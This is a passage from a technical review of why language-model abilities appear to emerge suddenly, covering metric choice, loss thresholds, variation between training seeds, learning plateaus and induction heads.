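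This explains how accuracy can stall while the loss keeps falling, but not why accuracy should then jump. A jump requires many questions to improve over the same range of scale. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) suggest how this could happen. They tested 56 models and sorted the 14,042 questions in MMLU into ten groups by difficulty. Their metric used only the probability of the right option relative to the other options, so it did not depend on how the model divided the remaining probability among the wrong options.

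Wu and Lo found versions of the same pattern on six multiple-choice tasks. As training compute grew, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again. At first these trends largely cancelled, so the average barely moved. It began to climb steeply at about the point where scores on the easiest questions started rising for the second time. For example, if four increasingly large models score 40, 50, 45 and 60 on the easy questions and 20, 10, 15 and 30 on the hard ones, their averages are 30, 30, 30 and 45. The average stays flat and then jumps, although the scores on both groups of questions change throughout.

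One explanation for the hard questions, taken from earlier research, is that a model may first learn an easier task that leads it to the wrong answer. For example, one MMLU question asks for the end of the statement "The second law of thermodynamics tells us that heat doesn't flow from". Models trained with less than about 3×10^22 FLOP gave an average probability of 0.18 to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the statement said "does". A slightly better model that still overlooks the negation could be more confident in the wrong answer and so score lower.

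How Wu and Lo sorted the questions may account for part of the pattern. They measured difficulty by how well models below the jump did on each question, and then plotted the scores of those same models. Models that know nothing about the answers could still become more confident in their guesses as they grow, and tend to make the same guesses. The questions they guess right would then land in the easy group and show rising scores, while the others would land in the hard group and show falling scores. These opposite trends would appear even if the questions were equally difficult. Measuring difficulty with a separate set of models would test this. Wu and Lo caution that the pattern may not hold on every benchmark and that their method applies mainly to multiple-choice tasks.

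### Does partial credit measure the right thing?

The most common reply to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo is that people often need complete success. Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and partial credit for 37 does little to show whether the model can add. Koyejo defends partial credit in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, arguing that a model that gets most of the digits right is better than one that gets none.

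Token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to turn a model's answer into the correct one, is an imperfect measure of closeness. If the right answer is 400 and each digit is a token, 399 has three wrong tokens and 900 has only one, although 399 is much closer in value. A smooth curve under this metric therefore doesn't necessarily show that the answers are becoming more useful.

The economics paper *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that one metric can show the gap between American and Chinese AI growing while a similar metric shows it shrinking, and that which is right depends on how much each improvement is worth in use. An answer with one wrong digit may still help a student checking homework, but the same error would make a bank transfer wrong. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also accept that the best metric depends on human preferences.

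For tasks with many steps, measuring complete success can show progress that is obscured by average accuracy per step. If a model completes each step with probability p and can't correct its mistakes, its chance of completing the whole task falls to one half at ln 0.5 / ln p steps. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to per-step accuracy, but it extends this length from 69 steps to 693. Sinha and colleagues use the formula to argue that gains which look small on short tests can be very valuable in long tasks. Their own experiment showed that p does not stay constant in real models, so these figures are only a guide. Still, a tenfold increase in the length of task a model can finish is a real change in what it can do, and the smoother metric misleadingly makes that change look small.

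Another reply, which CSET also raises, is that a smooth metric devised after a jump may not have helped anyone predict it. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities remain unpredictable in this sense, because the work does not explain which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when.

It is also hard to know in advance what to measure. Addition can easily be divided into the digits of the answer, but Windows on Theory points out that for many real tasks, especially those involving reasoning, nobody may know how to break the task into simpler, predictable parts until a model has solved it. Predictability is partly an empirical matter, and researchers have since forecast some exact-match scores from smaller models. These replies leave the main finding intact, because an exact-match jump can be important and hard to foresee without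 the network itself having changed suddenly.

### Tasks that bend under continuous scores

Some tasks' scores stay flat and then rise even under a continuous metric, which more directly challenges the view that sudden gains come from the choice of score. Wei reports that on a task of transcribing words into the phonetic alphabet, the curve of cross-entropy loss against model size bends sharply. On another task, several metrics that give partial credit all rise steeply at the same model size.

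Hu and colleagues found a subtler departure from the p^L formula. Under the formula, plotting ln(−ln(success rate)) against the logarithm of model size gives a straight line, whose slope shows the exponent a. They used their repeated sampling to measure success on eight BIG-bench tasks in which the model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of the tasks the line bent, which means success grew faster than any fixed exponent allows.

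A task with many steps would not produce this bend. Hu and colleagues proved that if every step follows the formula with its own exponent, the combined success rate bends the other way, because the slowest-improving step increasingly limits it. They suggest that larger models may instead switch to a better internal method for the task. They call their test of this idea superficial, and the evidence covers only 20 questions per task and models of at most 2.4 billion parameters. Still, the result makes precise the claim that a gain is faster than the metric can explain.

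The most detailed evidence that scores can stay flat under continuous metrics comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, in which Du and colleagues compared task scores with pre-training loss. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 datasets. They also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens each.

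Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. On eight of the datasets, which included general-knowledge questions and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats and then began to rise. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the math word problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of those problems. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four, so the evidence for the threshold comes mainly from the three longer training runs.

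Du and colleagues then checked whether the metrics caused the abrupt gains. On MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with the average probability that the model gave to the right option. This also stayed flat until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, however, improved well before that threshold, which at first sight supports Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo.

However, the Brier score, for which lower is better, can improve without a model learning anything about the questions, as the loss did in the LaMDA results above. On a question with four options, a model that always gives each option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 0 when A is right and 2 when A is wrong, so it averages 1.5 if A is right a quarter of the time. The first model's score is half the second's, but both ignore the question and get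 a quarter of the answers right. Only a score below 0.75 is better than an uninformed guess, and the trained models did not score below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA curves that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had made smooth by using the Brier score. They think only the largest LaMDA model did better than uninformed guessing on the four tasks shown. This isn't conclusive, because it depends on a guess about how the scores were scaled for the number of options. But it shows that a smooth curve is good evidence of gradual learning only if the metric rewards knowledge of the answers.

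The evidence for the threshold also has gaps. The check with continuous metrics covered the two exams but not the word problems, where an answer counts only if it is exactly right, so the p^L argument could still explain the flat part of those curves. The four datasets also cover only two kinds of task, each in two languages. A flat average can also combine opposite trends, which Wu and Lo found among the same MMLU questions before the average rose. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking an apparent jump on groups of questions of different difficulty as well as under a continuous metric, and the MMLU result passes only the continuous-metric check. Like Du and colleagues, however, Wu and Lo found that the average MMLU score rose sharply past the threshold, even under their continuous metric.

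Du and colleagues report that scores stay flat until the loss falls below 2.2, then climb gradually. The slope of the curve changes quickly at this threshold, but the score does not jump, so a model with a loss just under 2.2 does not score far above chance. A developer who tested models at closely spaced losses would see the rise begin slowly.

The figure of 2.2 is specific to the text and tokens Du and colleagues used, and losses measured on different text are not directly comparable.

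Continuous measures can also change abruptly within a single training run. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several statistics of a small network's language during training, including word length and vocabulary, and found that they shifted abruptly together. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) draws partly on such evidence to conclude that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. Two networks of the same size can therefore differ greatly if only one has gone through such a change. Zhao and colleagues found that repeated training runs can fall into two such groups even under continuous metrics.

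## Differences between training runs of the same size

Developers usually train one network of each size, so reading a trend from a plot of scores against size means assuming that each network is typical of its size. Zhao and colleagues argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (ICML 2026) that this can be misleading. For some skills, training runs that differ only in their random seed fall into two distinct groups, those that learn the skill and those that do not. Larger networks are more likely to learn it, but even if that likelihood grows gradually, a plot with one run per size can show a sudden jump. Most of the experiments also appear in an earlier version of the paper, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025).

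### A mixture of successes and failures

Let P be the probability that a run of a given size learns the skill. The average score over many runs of that size is then

mean score = P × (mean of successes) + (1 − P) × (mean of failures)

Suppose that a successful run always scores 90 and a failed run always scores 5, and that P rises steadily over four sizes.

| Network | P | Mean score | Most common score |
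|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.2 | 22 | 5 |
| Second | 0.4 | 39 | 5 |
| Third | 0.6 | 56 | 90 |
| Largest | 0.8 | 73 | 90 |

The mean rises by 17 points at each step, while the most common score jumps once, from 5 to 90.

A researcher who trains one network of each size gets a single random result from each row. These four results have a 54 per cent chance of showing one clean jump, which can come at any of the three steps, and a 39 per cent chance of including a network that fails although the next smaller one succeeded. If P rises slowly across the sizes in a model family, published results should often show such reversals. If reversals are rare, P probably goes from near 0 to near 1 between neighbouring sizes, and averaging over many seeds would not make the curve gradual.

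The mean score can also rise because successful runs get better. In a workshop version of the work, Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024) found that adding layers to a network mainly changed the chance of success, while widening the layers mainly improved the scores of successful runs.

### Counting and addition beyond the training length

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. Transformers process text through a stack of layers, each with one or more attention heads, which select the earlier tokens to draw on. In the counting task, the network receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. In the addition task, it writes the digits of a sum from last to first, with labels that show which digits belong together. Networks trained on counting examples of length up to 30 were tested at length 60, and those trained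 on addition examples of length up to 35 were tested at length 40. At each size, the researchers trained 250 networks to count and 200 to add, and marked an answer as correct only if it matched the right answer exactly.

At many network sizes, addition scores clustered near the top and bottom of the scale. As networks gained layers or heads, the most common score jumped. The share of runs above 20 per cent accuracy and the average score of those runs rose gradually, except when the number of layers went from two to three.

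Zhao and colleagues also plotted the scores for each seed number across network sizes. On the counting task, the curve for seed 93 jumps, while the curve for seed 205 climbs steadily. The contrast is vivid but weak evidence, because these two curves are the most extreme of 250. The researchers also note that a seed number has no consistent meaning across sizes, since it produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different shapes. The distribution of scores at each size is much better evidence.

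The mean score can fall while successful networks improve if fewer runs succeed. When Zhao and colleagues widened a four-layer network, the mean score fell over a range of widths and then recovered. The runs that scored above 50 per cent kept getting better, but fewer runs reached that level. For example, if the share of successful runs falls from 90 to 60 per cent while their mean score rises from 70 to 80 and failed runs stay at 10, the overall mean falls from 64 to 52.

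Runs can split into two groups when more than one rule fits the training data. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main auxiliary. The rules differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Networks that learn either rule score about 100 per cent on sentences like those in training. On sentences where the rules differ, networks that move the main auxiliary score about 100 per cent and networks that move the first score about 0.

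The scale of a network's starting weights also affects which procedure it learns. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) reports that about half the seeds lead to each algorithm when the starting weights are very small, but nearly all lead to the one that fails on longer lists when the weights are very large. A developer who changes this scale along with the network's size could therefore raise or lower P.

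### Minimum capacity and typical success

Zhao and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to measure how the whole distribution of scores changes with size, comparing each size with the largest. When two sizes have the same number of runs, this distance is the root mean square difference between their scores, paired in order from lowest to highest.

For addition, the distance fell sharply when the networks went from two layers to three, or from one head per layer to two. High-scoring runs appeared at these sizes, though the scores of failing runs had not risen gradually beforehand. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity the task requires. Networks had to be considerably larger before most seeds succeeded, so a plot with one run per size is likely to show a jump well above the smallest size that can learn the task.

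A network size may have the capacity for a task even if every run fails. If none of 200 runs succeeds, the success probability P could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. A network may also have weights that would solve the task but that training almost never finds. The evidence for a real limit is stronger for counting, where single-layer networks of every width were nearly perfect at length 30 and failed at length 60.

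A handful of runs can miss an ability that networks of a given size can learn. If each run has a 20 per cent chance of learning the ability, five runs will all fail about a third of the time, and a developer would need 14 runs for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that networks of that size are safe.

### Retraining part of a language model

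Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from two existing models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have about 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then trained the whole network further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU's auxiliary training set. They did this 80 times for each mixture, with new random weights each time, although an appendix gives 20 for the mixtures used with the larger model.

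The 2025 version reports results from 20 reinitialisations. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero on the MMLU test. At 10 per cent they split into two groups, and above 20 per cent they all beat the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all beat guessing at 10 per cent. Increasing the share of MMLU data thus had much the same effect as using a larger model.

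The scoring rule does not explain the two groups, which remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous loss. Their dip test measured how far the results departed from the closest distribution with a single peak. For the smaller model with 10 per cent MMLU data, the p-value was below 0.001, so a single-peaked distribution would produce such a large departure less than once in a thousand times. The loss also revealed separate groups among low-scoring models that accuracy had merged.

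Zhao and colleagues ran a similar check on the small transformers. They took the probability of the least likely correct token in each answer and averaged it over the test. The runs still fell into two groups on both tasks, although failing runs were more spread out on counting than on addition.

The MMLU experiment explains the jumps in published MMLU scores less convincingly. Models in the low group scored near zero, well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the required format. Some models in the high group gave valid answers but did no better than guessing. The two groups therefore differ mainly in whether a model has relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question, whereas published curves usually start at about 25 per cent.

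Question format may still affect those curves. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 210 billion tokens each, varying only the starting weights. The models averaged 25.9 per cent on MMLU when they had to choose the letter of an answer, but 37.5 per cent when the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer texts. The models could pick out some correct answers by their text but not yet by their letter. In a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model, the letter-based score jumped after about 800 billion tokens, under both accuracy and a continuous score. Madaan and colleagues report only one such run, so their results do not show whether the jump would come at the same point with other seeds.

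The Qwen experiment is also weak evidence of how often full pre-training produces two groups. All the runs at a given size started with the same lower layers, which kept most of what the original model had learned. Runs from scratch could vary more because every layer would start differently, or vary less because they would see far more data. According to the 2025 version, the smaller models went through the data twice and the larger ones five times. The researchers did this to let both sizes converge, but the larger models' reliability may partly come from longer training.

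### What the results mean for the debate

These results support the view that some sudden gains reflect real differences between networks. Two networks with the same size and training data can differ greatly on a skill, even when it is measured with a continuous metric. The minimum capacity for addition is also consistent with the idea that networks below a certain size cannot learn some abilities. However, some runs above the minimum still fail, which is evidence against the stronger claim that a particular size reliably produces an ability.

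Sceptics of emergence can point out that an apparent jump may reflect a gradual rise in P, and that part of the jump comes from how researchers collect their data. But they cannot attribute every jump to the choice of metric. The metric can explain the jumps on some tasks, and the presence of two groups of runs can explain the jumps on others. GPT-3's multiplication answers, for example, improved steadily under partial credit, so the metric is enough to explain the steep rise in exact match.

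P and the score of a single network suit different purposes. A forecaster predicting what a planned model will probably be able to do needs P. Someone using the finished model needs the score of that one network, which either has the skill or lacks it. A smooth average over 200 seeds would not help a developer whose only large run had unexpectedly learned something dangerous.

### Do larger models still vary?

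Few researchers repeat large training runs. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on training language models across several machines, reports one seed per configuration and says other recent pre-training studies do the same because of the cost. Repeated runs mostly show small differences in average scores. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. Across the ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained, the standard deviation was about 1.1 points or less on 12 of 13 benchmarks, and the exception had only 100 questions. But on MMLU and two sets of mathematics problems, all ten models scored near the bottom of the scale, so those tests could not reveal a split between runs that appears only later.

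Results for smaller models are mixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 runs of Pythia, a family of openly available models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. The only two outliers, both with 410 million parameters, had sudden spikes in their training loss. By contrast, *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the order of the training data stayed the same.

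A stable average can hide large differences in particular skills. Suppose that a benchmark draws equally on 1,000 skills and that each run has an independent 50 per cent chance of learning each one. The scores would have a single peak and a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, but any two runs would differ on about half the skills. The Pythia runs show some signs of this. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often models with different seeds gave the same answers on two benchmarks, and found agreement of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing. But *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* examined the same runs on single tasks and confirmed that some small models never learn to continue a repeated string, while all ten runs succeed at 160 million parameters and at 410 million.

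Success could become nearly certain in large networks because they have more chances to find a solution. If a network has k components and each has an independent probability q of starting close enough to a solution to learn it, then

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If each component independently has a 5% chance of starting with values that let it learn quickly, the chance that at least one does is 40% with 10 components, 92% with 50 and 99% with 100. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) provides some evidence that starting values matter in this way, using a task where the answer depends on 5 of 50 input bits. After training a network with 100 neurons, the researchers kept the five with the largest weights, returned them to their starting values and trained them alone. These five learned quickly, while most random groups of five did not. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly*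 (2026) similarly compares the attention heads of a language model to lottery tickets.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) also found that larger models become more alike. It compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models moved apart early in training, and then the larger ones slowly converged again, while the smaller ones never did.

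The lottery formula is too simple to show that training at large scale will always succeed. It implies that P always rises with width, but on the counting task P fell over a range of widths. It also applies to only one skill at a time. A frontier model may learn to copy a string with any seed, but still need a lucky seed to learn a much harder skill that only the largest models can learn. To check this, developers would have to repeat some of their most expensive training runs.

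## Why learning can stall and then speed up

A network that lacks a skill when training ends may have been unable to learn it, or it may not have trained for long enough. The loss on a task often stays on a plateau for thousands of steps and then falls quickly. If larger networks leave the plateau sooner, the length of training partly determines which sizes seem to have the skill. A network with only two weights can produce a plateau, even without a harsh scoring rule.

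### Two weights in a row

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks whose layers only multiply and add. In the simplest case, an input x passes through a weight v and then a weight w, so the output is vwx. Suppose the right output is sx. The loss is then proportional to (s − vw)², and gradient descent with small steps changes the weights at the rates

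τ dv/dt = w(s − vw)

τ dw/dt = v(s − vw)

where τ is a time constant that shrinks as the step size grows. The rate for each weight contains the other weight as a factor. If both weights start near zero, both barely move, however large the error is.

If the weights start equal, they stay equal. Their product a = vw, the strength that the network has learned so far, then obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

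and the solution, starting from a₀, is an S-shaped curve:

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) e^(−2st/τ))

With s = 1, two starting values give the following times.

| Starting value a₀ | 10% learned | 50% learned | 90% learned | Rise from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.4τ | 3.5τ | 4.6τ | 2.2τ |
| 0.000001 | 5.8τ | 6.9τ | 8.0τ | 2.2τ |

Making the starting value a thousand times smaller lengthens the plateau by 3.5τ but doesn't change the rise that follows. The rise looks more sudden only because the plateau is longer.

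A network with a single weight can compute the same functions, but it has no plateau. Its weight obeys τ dw/dt = s − w, so it learns fastest at the beginning and is halfway after 0.7τ. The stall therefore comes from having two layers that depend on each other, not from the difficulty of the function.

The network also makes steady progress during the plateau. While a is small, it grows by a constant factor in each unit of time, so its logarithm rises linearly. This growth has little effect on the loss, which has fallen by only 19 per cent when a reaches 10 per cent of its final value.

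Real data contain many relationships between inputs and outputs. Saxe and his co-authors split them into independent components, each with its own strength s, and showed that the time to learn a component is roughly proportional to 1/s. If two components have strengths 1 and 0.25, and the network's learned strength for each starts at 0.001, the network learns half of the strong one by 3.5τ and half of the weak one by 11τ, so the loss drops, levels off and drops again.

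The exact solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the starting weights keep the components from interfering with one another. In simulations that started from small random weights, the formula was still a good approximation, and a nonlinear network trained on the same data behaved similarly. Saxe and colleagues caution that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

### Hidden progress on sparse parity

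In the two-weight network, the error is informative from the start, but the network is slow to respond to it. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a task on which a partly correct answer does not reduce the error. In this task, called sparse parity, the input is a string of n random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network must find which k bits matter.

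Suppose the label is the parity of three bits out of 50, which leaves 19,600 possible triples. Someone who knows two of the right bits still can't predict the label, because the third is equally likely to flip it or leave it unchanged. Every wrong triple also predicts the label no better than chance. A few dozen examples contain enough information to identify the right triple, but if a method can only measure how well each guess correlates with the label, the number of guesses it needs grows roughly as n^k, where n is the number of bits and k is the number that determine the label.

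Gradient descent nevertheless gets a faint signal, because a neuron responds to many bits at once. In an example with five bits, the first two determine the label, and a neuron's weights all start at 1, so it is active when most of the bits are +1. Under the simple loss that Barak and his co-authors use for this illustration, each weight changes in proportion to the average of label × bit over the inputs that activate the neuron.

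For the first bit, label × bit is x₁x₂x₁, which equals x₂. Since x₂ tends to be +1 when most bits are, the average is positive, at 3/16. For the third bit, label × bit is x₁x₂x₃, which averages −1/16. Gradient descent therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers the three irrelevant ones by a third as much. The first update already separates the relevant bits from the others, even though no single bit predicts the label.

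This gap shrinks quickly as the task grows, in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2), where n is the total number of bits and k is the number of relevant ones. Detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples, or about 125,000 when four of 50 bits are relevant. In small batches the gap is much smaller than the noise, but it pushes in the same direction at every step, while the noise mostly cancels out.

Once the relevant weights start to grow, each makes the others grow faster. Barak and colleagues analysed an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums together, so each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. With k = 3 and every weight starting at 1, the relevant weights obey dw/dt = w². They take 0.5 units of time to grow from 1 to 2, another 0.4 to reach 10 and only 0.09 more to reach 100. Until the relevant weights outweigh the many irrelevant ones, the network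 does little better than chance. Barak and colleagues proved that for k of at least 3, as the number of bits grows, such a network spends nearly all its training time with an error of 49 per cent or more.

Several experiments count against blind search as the explanation for a plateau followed by sudden success. In a blind search, training would wander until it happened upon the answer, and it would be as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one. Some runs would therefore finish very early, but in a million runs of one small task, none finished far ahead of the typical time. Runs that began with the same weights took similar times even when they saw different data. The largest change in any weight since the start of training also grew throughout the plateau, and it grew differently when the labels were pure noise.

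Widening a network shortens the wait only up to a point. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, Barak and colleagues found diminishing returns from extra width, since many copies of a gradual process finish at about the same time. Width matters more when examples are limited. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* reports 50 runs at each combination of width and dataset size, in which wider networks succeeded with less data. The paper also proves that gradient descent on noisy estimates will probably fail unless the product of parameters, training steps and examples grows with the number of candidate subsets. Going from three bits out of 50 to three out of 100 multiplies the number of subsets by about eight. A developer can meet the higher requirement with a larger network, a longer run or more data, so the size at which a network first succeeds depends on training time and data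 as well as the task.

### Induction heads

Language models go through a sudden change of this kind early in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced it to pairs of attention heads that continue repeated text. If a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, the pair makes "Dursley" more probable. A head in a lower layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. A head in a higher layer, the induction head, then finds the token whose record is "Mrs" and copies that token, "Dursley". The induction head can't find the right token until the lower head supplies the records, much as neither weight in the two-weight network can change much while the other is near zero.

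Olsson and her co-authors examined 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th, which shows how well a model uses what it has already read. This difference was below 0.15 nats until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4 nats, where it stayed. Induction heads formed in the same window. The average loss over all text also showed a visible bump, which is unusual because few skills affect enough tokens to change the average noticeably.

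Models with one layer never made the change, as expected if it takes two heads in different layers. When the researchers altered the attention mechanism so that a head could match on the preceding token directly, one-layer models made the change and deeper models made it earlier. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from earlier text. For large models, the evidence is only that the heads formed at the same time as the change, in one run per model and with as few as 15 snapshots. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) later found the same timing in a small artificial task, where the loss fell suddenly to near zero as the heads formed.

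Later work has made the timing fairly predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the number of training steps U before the heads form as

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of passages in a batch and C the number of tokens in each passage. With passages of 1,024 tokens, batches of 16 give about 2,800 steps and batches of 128 about 1,300. The larger batch brings the heads earlier when counted in steps but later when counted in tokens, at 170 million instead of 46 million. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding the number of parameters to the formula did not significantly improve it.

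Longer passages bring induction heads sooner in natural text, according to the formula above, but delay them in artificial tasks. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) that, on a minimal task, the time induction heads take to form grows with the square of the passage length. Aoyama and colleagues cite a similar delay reported in *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025). They suggest that longer passages make the right token harder to find, but that longer passages of ordinary text also contain more repeated pairs and provide more tokens per training step.

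If repeated pairs are too rare or too unreliable, the plateau may never end. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on artificial text in which 10 per cent of tokens were the second occurrence of the first token in a pair. Induction heads formed when the pair's second token followed at least 30 per cent of the time, but not when it followed 20 per cent of the time or less. Training time was limited, so the heads might have formed later. Dong argues in *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) that there is a true minimum, below which the heads never form. A 70-million-parameter model never formed them when repeated passages made up 20 per cent of the training mix, even with batches eight times larger. It always formed them at 35 per cent.

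### Random arrival times and missing attention patterns

Models learn other skills at much less regular times. For *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues examined the 50 Pythia runs described above, ten at each of five sizes. Pythia's developers published copies of each model throughout training, usually 1,000 steps apart, up to step 143,000. The researchers gave these checkpoints single prompts with one right next token. The prompts tested copying the end of a number sequence, repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two named people a sentence refers to. The researchers counted a skill as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the right token was the most probable.

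Models of the same size acquired the same skill at very different steps, and some small models never acquired it, as the section on differences between runs describes. Larger models acquired skills earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, an interval of less than 1 per cent of the run. Since probability is a continuous measure, an all-or-nothing metric can't have produced these jumps.

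Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had a skill with the one just before it. They recorded which tokens each attention head in the later checkpoint attended to while processing the prompt, then imposed these patterns on the same heads in the earlier checkpoint, leaving all other weights unchanged. Transplanting the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered most of the gain. On the copying task, for example, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to copy, and both were necessary.

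This is causal evidence that the attention patterns were the last thing the network needed to learn. The rest of the earlier network could already use the right information once its heads attended to the right places. But the two checkpoints were close together in training, so the experiment doesn't show that the rest of the network was ready long before. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by how much each one raised the probability of the right answer to the same prompt, which favours a large effect.

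Different prompts for the same task became solvable at different training steps, so a test that averages over many prompts would show a more gradual rise than any single prompt does. In the 410-million-parameter models, the most influential attention heads for two copying prompts overlapped nearly five times as much as chance would predict, so these prompts seem to rely on shared components even though they became solvable at different times.

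No one knows the correct attention pattern for ordinary language, so Baherwani and colleagues also built two tasks with known correct patterns. In the linear-map task, a model reads a string of random bits and outputs a second string, each bit of which is the parity of a few bits in the first, so the model must solve many sparse-parity problems at once. With 16 bits and three relevant bits for each output, the loss of a one-layer transformer fell in steps, each corresponding to one output bit. In the case they traced, two heads narrowed their attention to the relevant inputs as the loss fell. The order and timing of the steps varied with the seed.

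They then varied how many input bits mattered. With strings of 8 bits, the model learned every version. With 16 bits, it struggled most when about half of them mattered, and with 32 bits it usually made no progress in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on only one bit or on all of them. The number of possible combinations helps explain why the cases in between were harder, since there are 16 ways to choose one bit from 16 but 12,870 ways to choose eight.

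In the cellular-automaton task, the model reads rows of coloured cells. A hidden rule sets the colour of each cell from three neighbouring cells in the row before, and the model has to infer the rule and continue the pattern. The attention pattern is simple and stays the same, but longer rows make the relevant cells harder to find. As the researchers lengthened the rows from 4 to 256 cells, smooth loss curves turned into plateaus followed by drops. With 512 cells, no model made progress in 10,000 training steps. Changing the number of rules or colours mostly didn't affect the length of the plateau.

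When the researchers nudged the heads towards the correct pattern, the plateaus nearly vanished on both tasks. On the cellular automaton, learning began after about 100 steps regardless of row length. Adding heads also lowered the final loss on both tasks, perhaps because each head searches separately for a useful pattern. This could explain why larger language models learn earlier, but the correct patterns in these tasks depend only on position, whereas an induction head has to respond to content. The Pythia experiments also cover only elementary skills in models with less than half a billion parameters.

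### From a jump in time to a jump across sizes

Suppose every model in a family trains for the same number of steps, and larger models learn a skill sooner. Only models above a certain size will learn it before training ends, so a plot of final scores against model size will show a jump at that size.

Dong gives an example from public Pythia checkpoints. The models learn to use a few labelled examples in the prompt to work out which label goes with which kind of item. The table shows when each model acquired this skill and what an evaluator would have found after three lengths of training.

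| Parameters | Skill arrives at step | After 2,000 steps | After 5,000 steps | After 143,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | not by step 143,000 | absent | absent | absent |
| 160 million | about 12,400 | absent | absent | present |
| 410 million | 3,933 | absent | present | present |
| 1 billion | 3,822 | absent | present | present |

After 2,000 training steps, no model has the skill, so there is no jump. After 5,000 steps, the skill seems to emerge between 160 and 410 million parameters, and after 143,000 steps, between 70 and 160 million. Dong thinks the smallest model lacks the capacity for the skill, but these results can't rule out that it only needs more training.

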